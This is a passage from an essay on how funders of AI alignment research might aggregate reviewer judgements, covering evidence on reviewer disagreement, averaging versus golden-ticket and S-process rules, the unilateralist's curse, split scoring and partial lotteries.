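| Broad agreement | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 7.5 | 0.25 | Yes | 1 of 20 |

Across all 60 proposals, disagreement is a useful sign, since 12.5% of the disputed proposals would be exceptional, compared with 5% of the others. But a researcher who could see only the funded proposals would find a rate of 1 in 20 in both groups and conclude that disagreement meant nothing. The researcher would miss the proposals with a lone supporter, because all the disputed proposals that were funded had only one critic.

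Barnett and colleagues' sample had the same gap. The institute scored applications from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The standard deviation of an application's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with its worst score but only 0.05 with its best, so disagreement mostly meant that someone disliked a project the rest of the panel approved of. The researchers acknowledged that applications with a lone supporter were unlikely to have won funding. Such applications aren't rare. In part of one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

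Barnett and colleagues also suggested that the subject of a disagreement might matter more than its size. Disagreement about methods may mean that the study won't work, while disagreement about goals may mean that one reviewer correctly sees a large benefit that the others miss. Disagreements about how to frame the problem are mostly about goals, but the institute's overall scores didn't record what reviewers had disagreed about.

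The panel mean is itself only a rough guide to impact. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* summarises the main evidence from the NIH. Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 100,000 funded projects and found that those with better scores produced more publications, patents and citations. But a top-scoring proposal was only about twice as likely to produce a one-in-a-thousand paper as a funded proposal at the 10th percentile. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and argued that scores predicted nothing outside the top few percent. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's analysis, partly because it used the logarithm of citations, which suits data with a few very large values.

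### Following the rejected papers

Unfunded projects often never happen, so nobody can find out how they would have gone, but a rejected conference paper already exists for other researchers to read and cite. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) used rejected papers to test the idea behind golden tickets, which let one reviewer override the rest of the panel. The study covered 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020 because of its unusual scoring scale.

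Wang imagined that the conference had a few extra places each year and compared ways of filling them with rejected papers. The largest number of extra places was 10% of the papers accepted that year, or 686 places in total. Wang compared the papers by their citation percentile after two years, among all submissions from the same year.

The rule closest to a golden ticket ranked papers by "minority support". For each paper, Wang took the gap between the two highest scores and subtracted the gap predicted by a linear regression on the panel mean and the number of reviewers. For example, a paper with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 3 has the same mean, 4.75, as one with scores of 8, 7, 3 and 1. The first ranks higher on minority support because it has one clear supporter and a gap of 4. The second has a gap of only 1, although its score variance is more than twice as large.

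| Rule | Papers chosen first | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | Best single review | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | Most disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | One reviewer far above the rest | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

At the 10% budget, papers chosen by panel mean averaged 7.75 citation percentile points higher than those chosen by minority support (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The conference would therefore have done better on this measure by accepting the papers that had only just missed the cut.

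Minority support did about as well as drawing lots. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference between them stayed within 5 percentile points either way. At the 10% budget, the interval was −3.30 to 0.63, which passes. At the 5% budget, it was −5.47 to 0.54, which narrowly fails, and at the 1% and 2% budgets the estimates were too imprecise to test. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results, and the 10% budget result would also have failed with a 3-point margin.

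A separate comparison paired papers from the same year with the same panel mean and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer whose score reached that year's estimated threshold for acceptance. Across 698 pairs with citation data, the papers with such a reviewer were only 0.17 points ahead, well within the range of chance.

The 7.75-point gap may make real golden tickets look worse than they are. Because Wang removed the effect of the panel mean, the minority-support rule could favour a paper with one mildly positive review and several terrible ones. A reviewer with a single ticket would probably save it for a paper they thought outstanding. The highest-score rule is closer to that behaviour, and it did nearly as well as the panel mean, but only because papers with one very high score also tend to have higher averages. Once Wang adjusted for the panel mean and number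 of reviewers, the rule's advantage over a lottery disappeared. A reviewer might also know things that don't show up in any score, but ICLR had no tickets to test this with.

At the 10% budget, score variance beat minority support by 3.02 points, but its lead over a lottery could have been chance. Over the conferences up to 2023, its lead over a lottery was 3.82 points and unlikely to be chance. At the 2024 conference, variance did 3.12 points worse than a lottery, which lowered the overall figure. Only the 2021 conference showed a clear gain on its own. Wang describes these results as exploratory.

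Wang could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers, mostly recent ones. Wang found records for at least 96% of rejections in each year up to 2021, but only 55–61% in each year after that. The panel mean stayed well ahead under all three assumptions Wang tried about the missing papers, including that they all ranked last. But if lone supporters were right mainly about papers that later became untraceable, Wang would not have detected it.

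The results also don't settle what happens to the most exceptional papers, because percentiles stop at 100. A paper that founds a new field counts for barely more than any other paper in the top 1%. Suppose one rule picks 100 papers that all land at the 55th percentile, and another picks 95 at the 50th and 5 that transform their fields, at the 99.9th. The first rule has the higher average, 55 to about 52.5. Wang says that an average can't rule out an advantage at the extreme, which is where supporters of golden tickets expect to find one.

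### Why other studies of papers differ

In *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, Wang, Xie, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that ICLR papers with more inconsistent reviews tended to receive more citations. They found the same tendency when they analyzed rejected papers alone.

The two results are compatible. Xie and colleagues tested whether citations tend to rise with inconsistency across many papers, while Wang tested whether ranking by disagreement picks better papers than other rules. Inconsistency can be associated with citations and still be a poor way to choose papers. In Wang's data, ranking by score variance came 4.72 points behind ranking by the panel mean. Papers with one harsh critic also count as inconsistent, so inconsistency can predict citations even if lone supporters have no special insight. The years covered may also matter. Xie and colleagues published in mid-2024,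 too early to include two years of citations for the 2024 conference, and Wang's figures for variance were better without that year.

Small panels also make disagreement hard to measure. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical error in estimating their variance from n reviewers is √(2 ÷ (n − 1)) times the true variance. With four reviewers, about the average for Wang's papers, the error is 82% of the true variance, and with ten it is 47%. Some of the ICLR papers with the highest measured variance will have ranked that high by luck, so the true relationship between disagreement and citations could be stronger than it appears. The biomedical applications had larger panels, but the lone supporters were missing there.

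Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured success differently, by how much a paper redirected later research, which a highly cited paper need not do. The main measure uses chains of citations to represent the work that led to a paper and the work that followed from it, then calculates how different the two are. Among 8,586 accepted ICLR papers, neither the mean review score (correlation −0.003) nor reviewer disagreement, measured as score variance (−0.005), helped predict how much a paper redirected research.

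These correlations cover only accepted papers, so they could miss lone supporters, just as the study of funded applications could. Huang also compared accepted papers with rejected ones that appeared elsewhere and found almost no difference in the average. But 71% of rejected papers never reappeared, and nobody knows what they might have led to.

Huang also labelled 1,119 papers "recognition-misaligned", meaning that they redirected research despite weak or disputed reviews. They aren't evidence that disputed papers do well, because Huang selected them for both their reviews and their influence. The comparison of topics is more useful. Relative to how much papers later affected the field's direction, reviewers scored those on fashionable topics such as text-to-video generation too high and those on safe reinforcement learning, a topic close to alignment, too low.

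Harsh reviews, much like disagreement, can look like a good sign when a study includes only accepted papers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used language models to analyse the reviews of 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. Papers that drew stronger criticism had more citations three years later, especially when reviewers had criticised their novelty or central concepts. Reviewers also disagreed more when criticism was stronger, though the study didn't test whether disagreement itself predicted citations. All 8,000 papers had been accepted, and a paper accepted despite harsh criticism probably has unusual strengths. An equally harsh review of a paper chosen at random might be a bad sign.

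### Directors who chose disputed proposals

The best evidence from real funding decisions comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency that funds high-risk energy technology. Outside experts score each proposal, but programme directors can disregard the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the directors' choices with the scores of 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015.

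Directors selected 31% of the proposals overall. Among proposals with the same mean score, the chance of selection rose by about 14 percentage points for each extra point of standard deviation on the agency's five-point scale. Directors seem to have preferred proposals with a champion. A high top score helped a proposal, while a low bottom score made no clear difference after controlling for the top score. Among proposals with at least three reviews, the effect of the standard deviation was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of the top score remained.

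Of 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would have missed out if the agency had ranked proposals by mean score. Goldstein and Kearney found that these projects performed as well on average as the others. They measured performance by publications, patents and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment. (Kearney works with an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.)

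This suggests that a knowledgeable director can back disputed proposals without an obvious loss. It doesn't show that disagreement was a sign of quality, because the directors also read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, and they turned down many disputed proposals. They may have seen merit that the scores didn't reflect, or the scores may have predicted so little that almost any sensible choice would have done as well. Five years is also too short to tell whether the agency funded the breakthroughs it was looking for.

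Wang's results don't contradict this, because Wang tested a formula that used only scores, while ARPA-E's directors could read the proposals and use their judgement to choose among them. Alignment funders that want to back disputed work may therefore learn more from studying who chooses, and what that person reads, than from calculating the variance in scores.

### Comparing rival framings by citations

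Apart from the ARPA-E study, nearly all of this research measures success mainly by citations. Citations are a crude but reasonable way to compare two papers on the same problem, but they work much less well when the papers frame the problem differently and one framing has more researchers than the other.

Suppose researchers who hold framing X publish 1,000 papers a year, those who hold framing Y publish 50, and each group cites only its own work. A paper important enough to be cited by a fifth of its group's new papers will gain 200 citations a year in X and 10 in Y. The hypothesis about disagreement concerns exceptional papers like this, whose citation totals depend heavily on how many people are available to cite them. The average paper won't necessarily be cited more in the larger group, because the average depends mostly on how many references authors include and how fast the group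 is growing. Group size matters in AI because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, ethics and safety papers seldom engage with the other field.

A researcher could correct for size by comparing each paper only with others from the same framing. This would help find the best work within X and within Y, but it would also give the two framings the same average by design, so it couldn't show whether money for X had done more good than money for Y.

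Citation counts also don't record why people cite a paper. Product developers might often cite a method that makes language models more truthful, even if a reviewer worried about AI takeover was right that it did nothing for safety. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers received significantly more citations from other fields but not from their own. So a new approach to alignment might look unimpressive to a funder that counted only citations from alignment researchers.

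None of these studies includes grants for alignment research. In Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal for MIRI, one expert's enthusiasm outweighed wider scepticism, but people who hold different framings would disagree about how much good the money did. To test the hypothesis properly, a funder would have to keep every reviewer's scores, record each reviewer's framing, and follow both rejected and successful applicants. Years later, it could ask experts from several framings to judge the resulting work without seeing the original scores.

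Such a study would need many proposals, because exceptional work is rare. If 10% of disputed proposals and 5% of the others led to exceptional work, researchers would need about 435 of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Alignment funders would probably have to pool their records to get that many.

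## Should a proposal need broad support or one strong advocate?

Funders have to combine several reviewers' scores into one decision long before anyone can tell which reviewer was right. If a funder averages the scores, a proposal needs support from most of the panel. A proposal needs only one strong advocate if each reviewer gets a golden ticket, which is the right to have one proposal funded even if the rest of the panel objects. Funders of alignment research have used both kinds of rule, and the choice matters most when reviewers disagree about a proposal because they understand the alignment problem differently.

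### Averaging the votes

The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund make grants almost entirely for work on how AI develops. Fund managers at both have scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score reached a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and four managers vote on two proposals. The first gets 5, 5, −1 and 0, which average 2.25, so it fails. The second gets 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average 2.75, so it passes, although nobody liked it as much as two of the managers liked the first. (With a threshold of 3, both would fail.)

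Under this rule, one enthusiastic manager can't get a proposal through alone. If one manager votes 5, the other three must average at least 1.67 to bring the mean up to 2.5. A lone opponent has more power, since a manager who thinks the proposal would do harm and votes −5 lowers the mean to exactly 2.5 even if the other three all vote 5. The negative half of the scale at least lets managers distinguish harmful work from useless work, which a scale from 1 to 10 does not.

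Averaging scores makes sense when managers agree on what the problem is and differ because they read a proposal quickly or scored it on a bad day, since their errors partly cancel out. It makes less sense when two managers think a proposal addresses the central problem and two think it addresses no problem at all, because the average then represents a lukewarm opinion that none of them holds.

An average can also hide the dispute from the funder. Oliver Habryka, who has worked on grants at both funds, thinks hiding disputes is a general fault of foundations. In a comment quoted in *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), he argued that a foundation's staff try to show the funder "a unified front" because they share a reputation. He didn't say whether the two AI funds do this.

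By 2026 neither fund relied only on its own votes. When Habryka launched a new funding platform, he explained in *Lightcone Commons* that each fund planned to put about $2 million into the platform's first round. A project can win money there if a single evaluator ranks it highly enough. Participating funds can still use their existing procedures to set their rankings, so a fund could average its managers' votes and then act as one advocate among several.

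### One reviewer's decision

The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given individual reviewers a decisive vote since 2017, according to Bloch and colleagues (2026). The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of such votes, known as golden tickets.

The effect of tickets, which let a reviewer fund a proposal without the panel's agreement, depends largely on how many each reviewer gets. If ten reviewers have one ticket each and the funder can afford 20 grants, at most half of the grants will go to proposals the panel would have rejected. Each reviewer also has a reason to save the ticket for an outstanding proposal. With ten tickets each, reviewers could fund proposals they only mildly preferred, and the panel's average score would hardly matter.

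Scientists seem to like the idea of backing divisive work. Biomedical researchers favored it in a choice experiment by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), perhaps because they thought a divided panel meant a chance of a large success. But backing a disputed biomedical project mostly risks wasting money, while some alignment reviewers fear that the wrong project could make AI more dangerous.

The evidence on results is mixed. Wang's imitation of a golden ticket did no better than a lottery at finding papers that people would cite. But ARPA-E's directors, who could read the proposals and the reviewers' comments, backed disputed projects without an obvious loss. Open Philanthropy also did something close to honoring a golden ticket when a single enthusiastic review led it to increase its support for MIRI.

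### How the S-process works

The most developed system of this kind in AI safety is the S-process, or simulation process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to advise funders, mainly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, on grants. It relies on temporary reviewers called recommenders, twelve of whom served in the 2024 round. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, described the procedure in detail in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024).

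An application normally has to win a speculation grant first, which is a quick advance from one of a few dozen people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisors have chosen. In 2024, any application with at least $10,000 in speculation grants went to the recommenders.

Each recommender then writes a marginal value function for each application, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The first dollars might pay the salary of a researcher who would otherwise leave, and later ones might pay for a nicer office. In earlier rounds, recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature in between. By 2024 they could build the function from straight segments. Mowshowitz explains that this made it easy to give an organisation's first $100,000 a very high priority and put little or no value on the rest of its request.

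The funder writes similar functions for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct the first dollar, the next dollar and so on. These functions determine each recommender's budget.

A computer then simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and each turn gives $1,000 to the application that the recommender values most, given what each application has already received. As an application receives more money, the recommender values further funding for it less, and another application moves to the top of their list. The turns continue until every budget is spent.

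After seeing the result, recommenders discuss their differences, revise their functions and run the simulation again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) had them choose discussion topics by approval voting, in which people can vote for as many options as they like. The funder watches the recommendations change and can adjust the final amounts.

The fund says it designed its process to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" rather than consensus, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. An applicant mostly needs to find what Mowshowitz calls a "champion".

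One advantage is that generous marking makes no difference. The simulation compares each value only with the same recommender's other values, so a recommender who doubles every number will fund exactly the same projects. In an ordinary panel, doubling every score would help all the proposals that person reviewed.

In this example, two recommenders evaluate three proposals. Recommender X works on agent foundations and values the FairBot proof at 9 per dollar and the audit of police facial recognition at 0. Recommender Y works on AI ethics and gives the proof 0 and the audit 9. Both give the test for sandbagging 5. For simplicity, we assume that these values stay constant until a proposal has all the money it can use, then drop to zero. The table compares the S-process, where X and Y each get half the budget, to a rule that spends the same total according to their average values.

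| Proposal | X's value | Y's value | Average | Most it can use | S-process, $60,000 in total | Averaging, $60,000 | S-process, $100,000 in total | Averaging, $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot proof | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Police audit | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Sandbagging test | 5 | 5 | 5 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

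With $60,000, the two rules fund different research. Under the S-process, X spends its $30,000 on the proof and Y spends its $30,000 on the audit, while averaging gives everything to the sandbagging test, which was nobody's favourite. With $100,000, the S-process recommenders fully fund their favourites and each has $10,000 left for the sandbagging test. So even under the S-process, a larger budget produces more grants with support from both sides.

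The size of each grant also depends on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If Tallinn let X allocate $40,000 of the $60,000 and Y the other $20,000, the proof would get $40,000 and the audit $20,000. Neither recommender could stop the other's grant.

Since 2024, SFF has also averaged all the recommenders' functions into a "synthetic mean" recommender with its own share of the money. This recommender accounted for about 9% of the amount recommended in 2024 and 10% in 2025. It can direct money to projects like the sandbagging test, which many people like but nobody puts first. A recommender's opinion of a project can also affect its funding even when that recommender would never spend money on it.

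Averaging brings back the problem of generous marking, since a recommender who writes larger numbers would have more effect on the average. The fund originally took an equally weighted average of the functions. In 2025 it instead weighted them to give each recommender the same influence.

### How many grants had support from one side only?

SFF publishes the source of each recommendation, so readers can see how often a grant depended on one group. In 2024 it divided the recommenders into three tracks, with six in the Main Track and three each in the new Fairness and Freedom Tracks. The fund calls a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts" don't avoidably decide people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power.

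The reason for the split was similar to the argument against averaging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that some values have become associated with the political left or right, and that bipartisan consensus can under-represent them even when everyone would benefit. Reviewers who hold a value especially strongly can give it more weight. The Fairness Track is the closest of the three to the AI ethics framing, and its 2025 recommenders included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had studied the divide between ethics and safety research.

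The table counts the grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The amounts include anything the averaged recommender added.

| Tracks that recommended money | Grants in 2024 | Amount in 2024 | Grants in 2025 | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54 | $9.9 million | 33 | $5.5 million |
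| Two | 20 | $6.9 million | 46 | $24.6 million |
| All three | 3 | $2.0 million | 9 | $4.3 million |
| None (averaged recommender only) | 3 | $0.2 million | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 80 | $19.0 million | 88 | $34.3 million |

In 2024, two thirds of the grants, accounting for just over half of the money, had the support of only one track. The Main Track alone backed 23 of these 54 grants, the Freedom Track 22 and the Fairness Track 9. The averaged recommender gave nothing to 36 of the 54. The Fairness and Freedom Tracks never both supported a grant unless the Main Track did too.

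Two similar-sized grants from 2025 show how the tracks could differ. The Agent Foundations Field Network got $165,000 for technical research. Of that, $97,000 came from the Freedom Track, $43,000 from the Main Track, $25,000 from the averaged recommender and nothing from the Fairness Track. A responsible AI lab at Cornell University got $170,000, all from the Fairness Track.

These counts are only a rough measure of disagreement. Each track has several members, so its support may come from one champion or six. A track that gave nothing may not have opposed the grant. Its money may have run out just before it reached the project, or other tracks may already have given the project as much as it could use.

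Recommenders sometimes give work less support because they expect others to fund it. Mowshowitz, who was in the Freedom Track, gave much less weight to programmes that recruit and train new researchers, partly because he expected others to favour them. He also saved money for organisations that would struggle to raise it elsewhere. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, got only $2,000 from his track in 2024, and he named it as an example of excellent work that other funders already recognised.

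The tracks didn't correspond neatly to framings either. Few applications made a strong case about freedom, so Mowshowitz still supported the causes he thought best, but ranked work directly about freedom higher than he otherwise would have. In 2025 SFF reported that recommenders had "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the distinction between tracks less meaningful.

The fall in grants from a single track, from 54 to 33, is therefore weak evidence that recommenders had come to agree. The budget also grew. The Freedom Track recommended almost $14 million in 2025, when the fund had expected $2–4 million, and a track with that much money will fund projects that other tracks also like, as in the $100,000 example. MIRI's funding shows the effect of one track's enthusiasm more clearly. It had $54,000 from the Freedom Track alone in 2024, then $1.56 million from the Freedom Track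 and $46,000 from the Main Track in 2025, though most of the 2025 total was a pledge to match other people's donations. The Main Track figure is hard to interpret because MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was a recommender on that track that year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the tracks for 2026, with $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the others. It also planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with their own recommenders, partly to fund work that earlier rounds may not have supported. Habryka's platform uses the same basic process but has no tracks, because he thinks tracks would add too many opinions to what should be neutral infrastructure.

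### The case for backing a minority view

A funder who doesn't know which framing is right can treat the choice as a bet. Suppose a funder puts 10% credence in a framing under which a project is worth 100, meaning that it thinks the framing has a 10% chance of being correct. Under every other framing, the project is worth 1. Its expected value is:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

A rival project is worth 5 under every framing, so the funder should prefer the divisive project. This would hold even if the funder's credence in the framing that favors the divisive project were only 5%, because the two projects have equal expected value at about 4%.

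Suppose that ten reviewers score both projects from 1 to 10, and that one of them holds the minority framing. The divisive project gets one 10 and nine 2s, an average of 2.8. The consensus project gets ten 5s, an average of 5, so averaging the scores reverses the order of the two projects.

The scoring scale causes more of the problem than the averaging does. The enthusiast thought the project was worth 20 times as much as the consensus project but could score it only twice as high. If the reviewers had estimated the project's value instead of scoring it, one would have written 100 and the other nine would have written 1. The average would then be 10.9, which equals the expected value.

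The match depends on the panel containing one supporter in ten. If five of the ten reviewers supported the project, the average would be 50.5, even though neither the project nor the funder's beliefs had changed. A funder that averages values is in effect using the share of reviewers who hold each framing as its own credence in that framing. It would do better to state its credences and weight the reviewers accordingly.

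A scale with no upper limit also lets reviewers exaggerate. An advocate who writes 1,000 instead of 100 would raise the average from 10.9 to 100.9. Reviewers gain less by exaggerating under golden tickets or the S-process. A reviewer with one ticket can use it only once, and a recommender who multiplies every value by ten doesn't change the resulting grants.

But this protection has a drawback, because neither rule accounts for how much stronger one reviewer's support is than another's. In the $60,000 example, X and Y valued their favourites at 9 and the sandbagging test at 5. If the funder thought their framings equally likely, each favourite had an expected value of 4.5 per dollar, so the sandbagging test was the better choice, but the S-process gave it nothing. If X and Y had valued their favourites at 20, averaging the values would have funded the favourites too. The expected-value argument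 therefore supports one-advocate rules only when the advocate sees far more value in the project than in the consensus alternative.

### When the other side sees harm

The calculation also assumed that the project was merely less useful if the minority framing was wrong. Suppose it would instead do harm, which the funder values at −20:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8

The funder should now reject the project. Its expected value is positive only if the funder's credence in the minority framing exceeds 16.7%, and is higher than the consensus project's only if that credence exceeds 20.8%. But a reviewer who holds the minority framing still values the project at 100, so a one-advocate rule will fund it.

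An alignment reviewer worried about takeover might, as Jha and colleagues argued, see research that makes language models more accurate as worse than a waste of money.

The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, whoever most overestimates its benefits will take it, so the action will happen more often than it should, even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless.

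Suppose a project would do harm, and each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it excellent. With one reviewer, the chance of funding it is 10%. If twelve reviewers each have a ticket to fund a project alone, and would use it on this one if they thought it excellent, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If seven of the twelve had to agree, the chance of funding it would be about 1 in 20,000.

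Real reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Reviewers who share a framing may all miss the same danger, so a majority is less reliable than this calculation suggests, and adding more such reviewers increases the risk from tickets by less. Reviewers also have too few tickets to use one on every project they like. The curse matters little if the worst outcome is a useless paper, because the funder loses only money. It is most serious for projects with irreversible effects, such as publishing a method that makes dangerous systems easier to build.

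SFF has some protection. Recommenders read one another's notes, and Tallinn can change the amounts at the end. Recommenders can also publicly disendorse a grant, but this doesn't block it. In 2024 at least two recommenders disendorsed a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which still received $119,000, all on the Freedom Track's recommendation. In 2025 at least two disendorsed a $667,000 grant to the company Ovelle Bio. The announcements don't explain the objections, so the recommenders may have objected to waste rather than harm.

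Habryka's platform has no way for a funder or evaluator to block another's grant, so an objector can only try to persuade. He expects its users to disagree strongly and wants them to criticise each other's plans while still sharing the cost of projects they both support. Funders split that cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a funder giving away $2 million and another giving away $1 million might both want a project to have at least $100,000. They would pay about $67,000 and $33,000. If the second funder wanted the project to have $150,000, it would pay the remaining $50,000 alone. This arrangement makes funders less tempted to wait for somebody else to pay.

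*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, whose author had just served as an SFF recommender, tentatively suggests that one advantage of an ordinary foundation may be that it avoids the unilateralist's curse. The author argues that an excellent foundation would also fund the best projects from several perspectives, but that bureaucracies tend to become cautious and settle on one viewpoint. The author also doubted that the S-process would weed out unworthy applicants, since recommenders who compete for a funder's money have good reason to say what the funder wants to hear. Habryka replied that evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another's recommendations in a way that colleagues at a foundation don't.

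Competition could make this criticism sharper, since recommenders gain when the funder trusts their rivals less. But critics help only if the funder listens to them and has time to judge who is right. A foundation that averages its managers' votes has a more dependable safeguard, because a score of −5 lowers the average even if the funder never hears the reason.

### How much an advocate can know

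One-advocate rules rely on the judgement of whoever backs the proposal, and SFF's recommenders work quickly. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most of them once, looked at some of the links, and investigated further only if he saw an early reason to be excited. Even then, he usually spent no more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone.

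He felt most confident when he had a signal that was hard to fake, such as excellent work he could check or a recommendation from someone he trusted. He acknowledged that this favoured insiders. So a proposal with an unfamiliar framing may fail to find a champion because nobody who understands it knows the recommenders, even though the process was meant to help unusual ideas.

The 2026 round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a recommender reported spending much more than the promised 30 hours on the required tasks and reading none of the applications in full. A representative of the company that runs the process replied that recommenders had to skim all the applications but form opinions on only 50. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the specific criticisms were valid and the process was under great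 strain, but still viewed it positively overall.

The same critic found that some value functions didn't match what the recommenders believed. One experienced recommender's functions implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After the critic objected, the recommender changed them for some applicants. Another participant, who thought the example might be theirs, replied that the original figures made more sense in context. Either way, recommenders have to supply much more detail for a marginal value function than for a score, and a hurried recommender can produce precise numbers that don't reflect their views.

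These problems don't show that averaging would choose better grants. The critic thought SFF's decisions were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and liked the basic idea of letting each perspective fund its best options. But hasty evaluation does more harm when one person's enthusiasm is enough to fund a proposal, because no second opinion offsets that person's mistakes. Habryka's platform addresses this by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. That should make advocates better informed, but it may also mean that fewer people who frame the problem differently read each proposal closely enough to object.

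### Scoring the problem and the work separately

A funder can't tell from reviewers' overall scores whether a lone advocate sees the problem differently or has missed a flaw in the method. Split scoring solves this by replacing the overall score with two questions: "Is this the right problem?" and "If it were, would the method work?" Suppose two reviewers hold framing X, two hold framing Y, and all four score each question from 1 to 10.

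| | Reviewer 1 (X) | Reviewer 2 (X) | Reviewer 3 (Y) | Reviewer 4 (Y) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal C, right problem? | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Proposal C, would it work? | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Proposal D, right problem? | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proposal D, would it work? | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

If each reviewer averaged the two answers into one score, both proposals would have a mean of 6, with two supporters and two doubters each. But the reviewers of proposal D disagree about whether the method would work, so the funder should ask another specialist, who might find the flaw or show that there isn't one. Another specialist wouldn't settle the dispute over proposal C, because its reviewers already agree that the work is sound.

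This suggests using a different rule for each question. A funder could let one strong advocate decide whether the problem is worth addressing, but average reviewers' scores for the work, at least among those who understand the method, because disagreement about the work is more likely to come from error. A golden ticket would be valid only for a proposal whose average score for the work reached, say, 7. An advocate could then overrule colleagues who frame the problem differently, but couldn't get a proposal funded if its proof was broken.

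Reviewers find it hard to judge the work separately from the problem it addresses. A reviewer who thinks agent foundations is pointless may look harder for mistakes in a FairBot proof, or give the method a low mark so that the proposal fails. Open Philanthropy's form for its advisors reduced this risk in 2016, when both advisors on the HOL paper credited its progress while doubting that the obstacle was real. A funder could go further by collecting reviewers' answers about the work before asking about the problem.

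A project is useful only if it addresses a real problem and also works, so funders should multiply the probabilities of each rather than add them. Suppose one proposal has a 5% chance of addressing a real problem and a 90% chance of working if it does, while another has chances of 50% and 30%. Multiplying gives 4.5% for the first and 15% for the second, whereas adding would wrongly favour the first, by 95 to 80. The funder should then multiply each result by how much good success would do.

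Neither question covers harm. A reviewer who answers 1 to "Is this the right problem?" might mean that the project would achieve nothing or that it would make a catastrophe more likely, and an advocate should be able to overrule only the first objection. The funder would need to ask separately whether and how the project could make things worse. Letting any reviewer veto a proposal as harmful would give the most pessimistic reviewer control over it, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Under a more workable rule, the funder would suspend the golden ticket when a reviewer describes a specific way the project could do harm, and would hear from both the objector and the advocate before deciding.

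## When does a lottery help?

A funder that can't tell which of several proposals is best can draw lots. In a full lottery, every eligible applicant has the same chance of a grant and nobody judges the proposals. In a partial lottery, reviewers screen the proposals first, and the funder draws only among those that pass.

Reviewers who frame the problem differently often can't agree on which proposal is best. A lottery can settle the matter, but how neutral it is depends on who decides which proposals enter.

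### Funders that draw lots

In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to use a partial lottery, for its Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000. Applicants write six pages. Three panel members, who don't know the applicants' names, vote on whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. Each proposal with at least two yes votes gets a random number from a spreadsheet, and the council funds proposals in the order of those numbers until the money runs out.

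*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scheme received 394 applications between 2013 and 2019. Panels rejected 308 of them, and the other 86 entered a draw that funded 56. Applications that reached the draw had a 65% chance of a grant, but only 22% reached it, so the panels still decided most outcomes.

Other funders use the draw differently. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany reports that in 2017 the jury for its Experiment! programme discussed 119 shortlisted proposals, approved 17 directly and entered 85 in a draw. The foundation has since ended the trial. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used draws since 2019, but only to choose between proposals close to the funding line.

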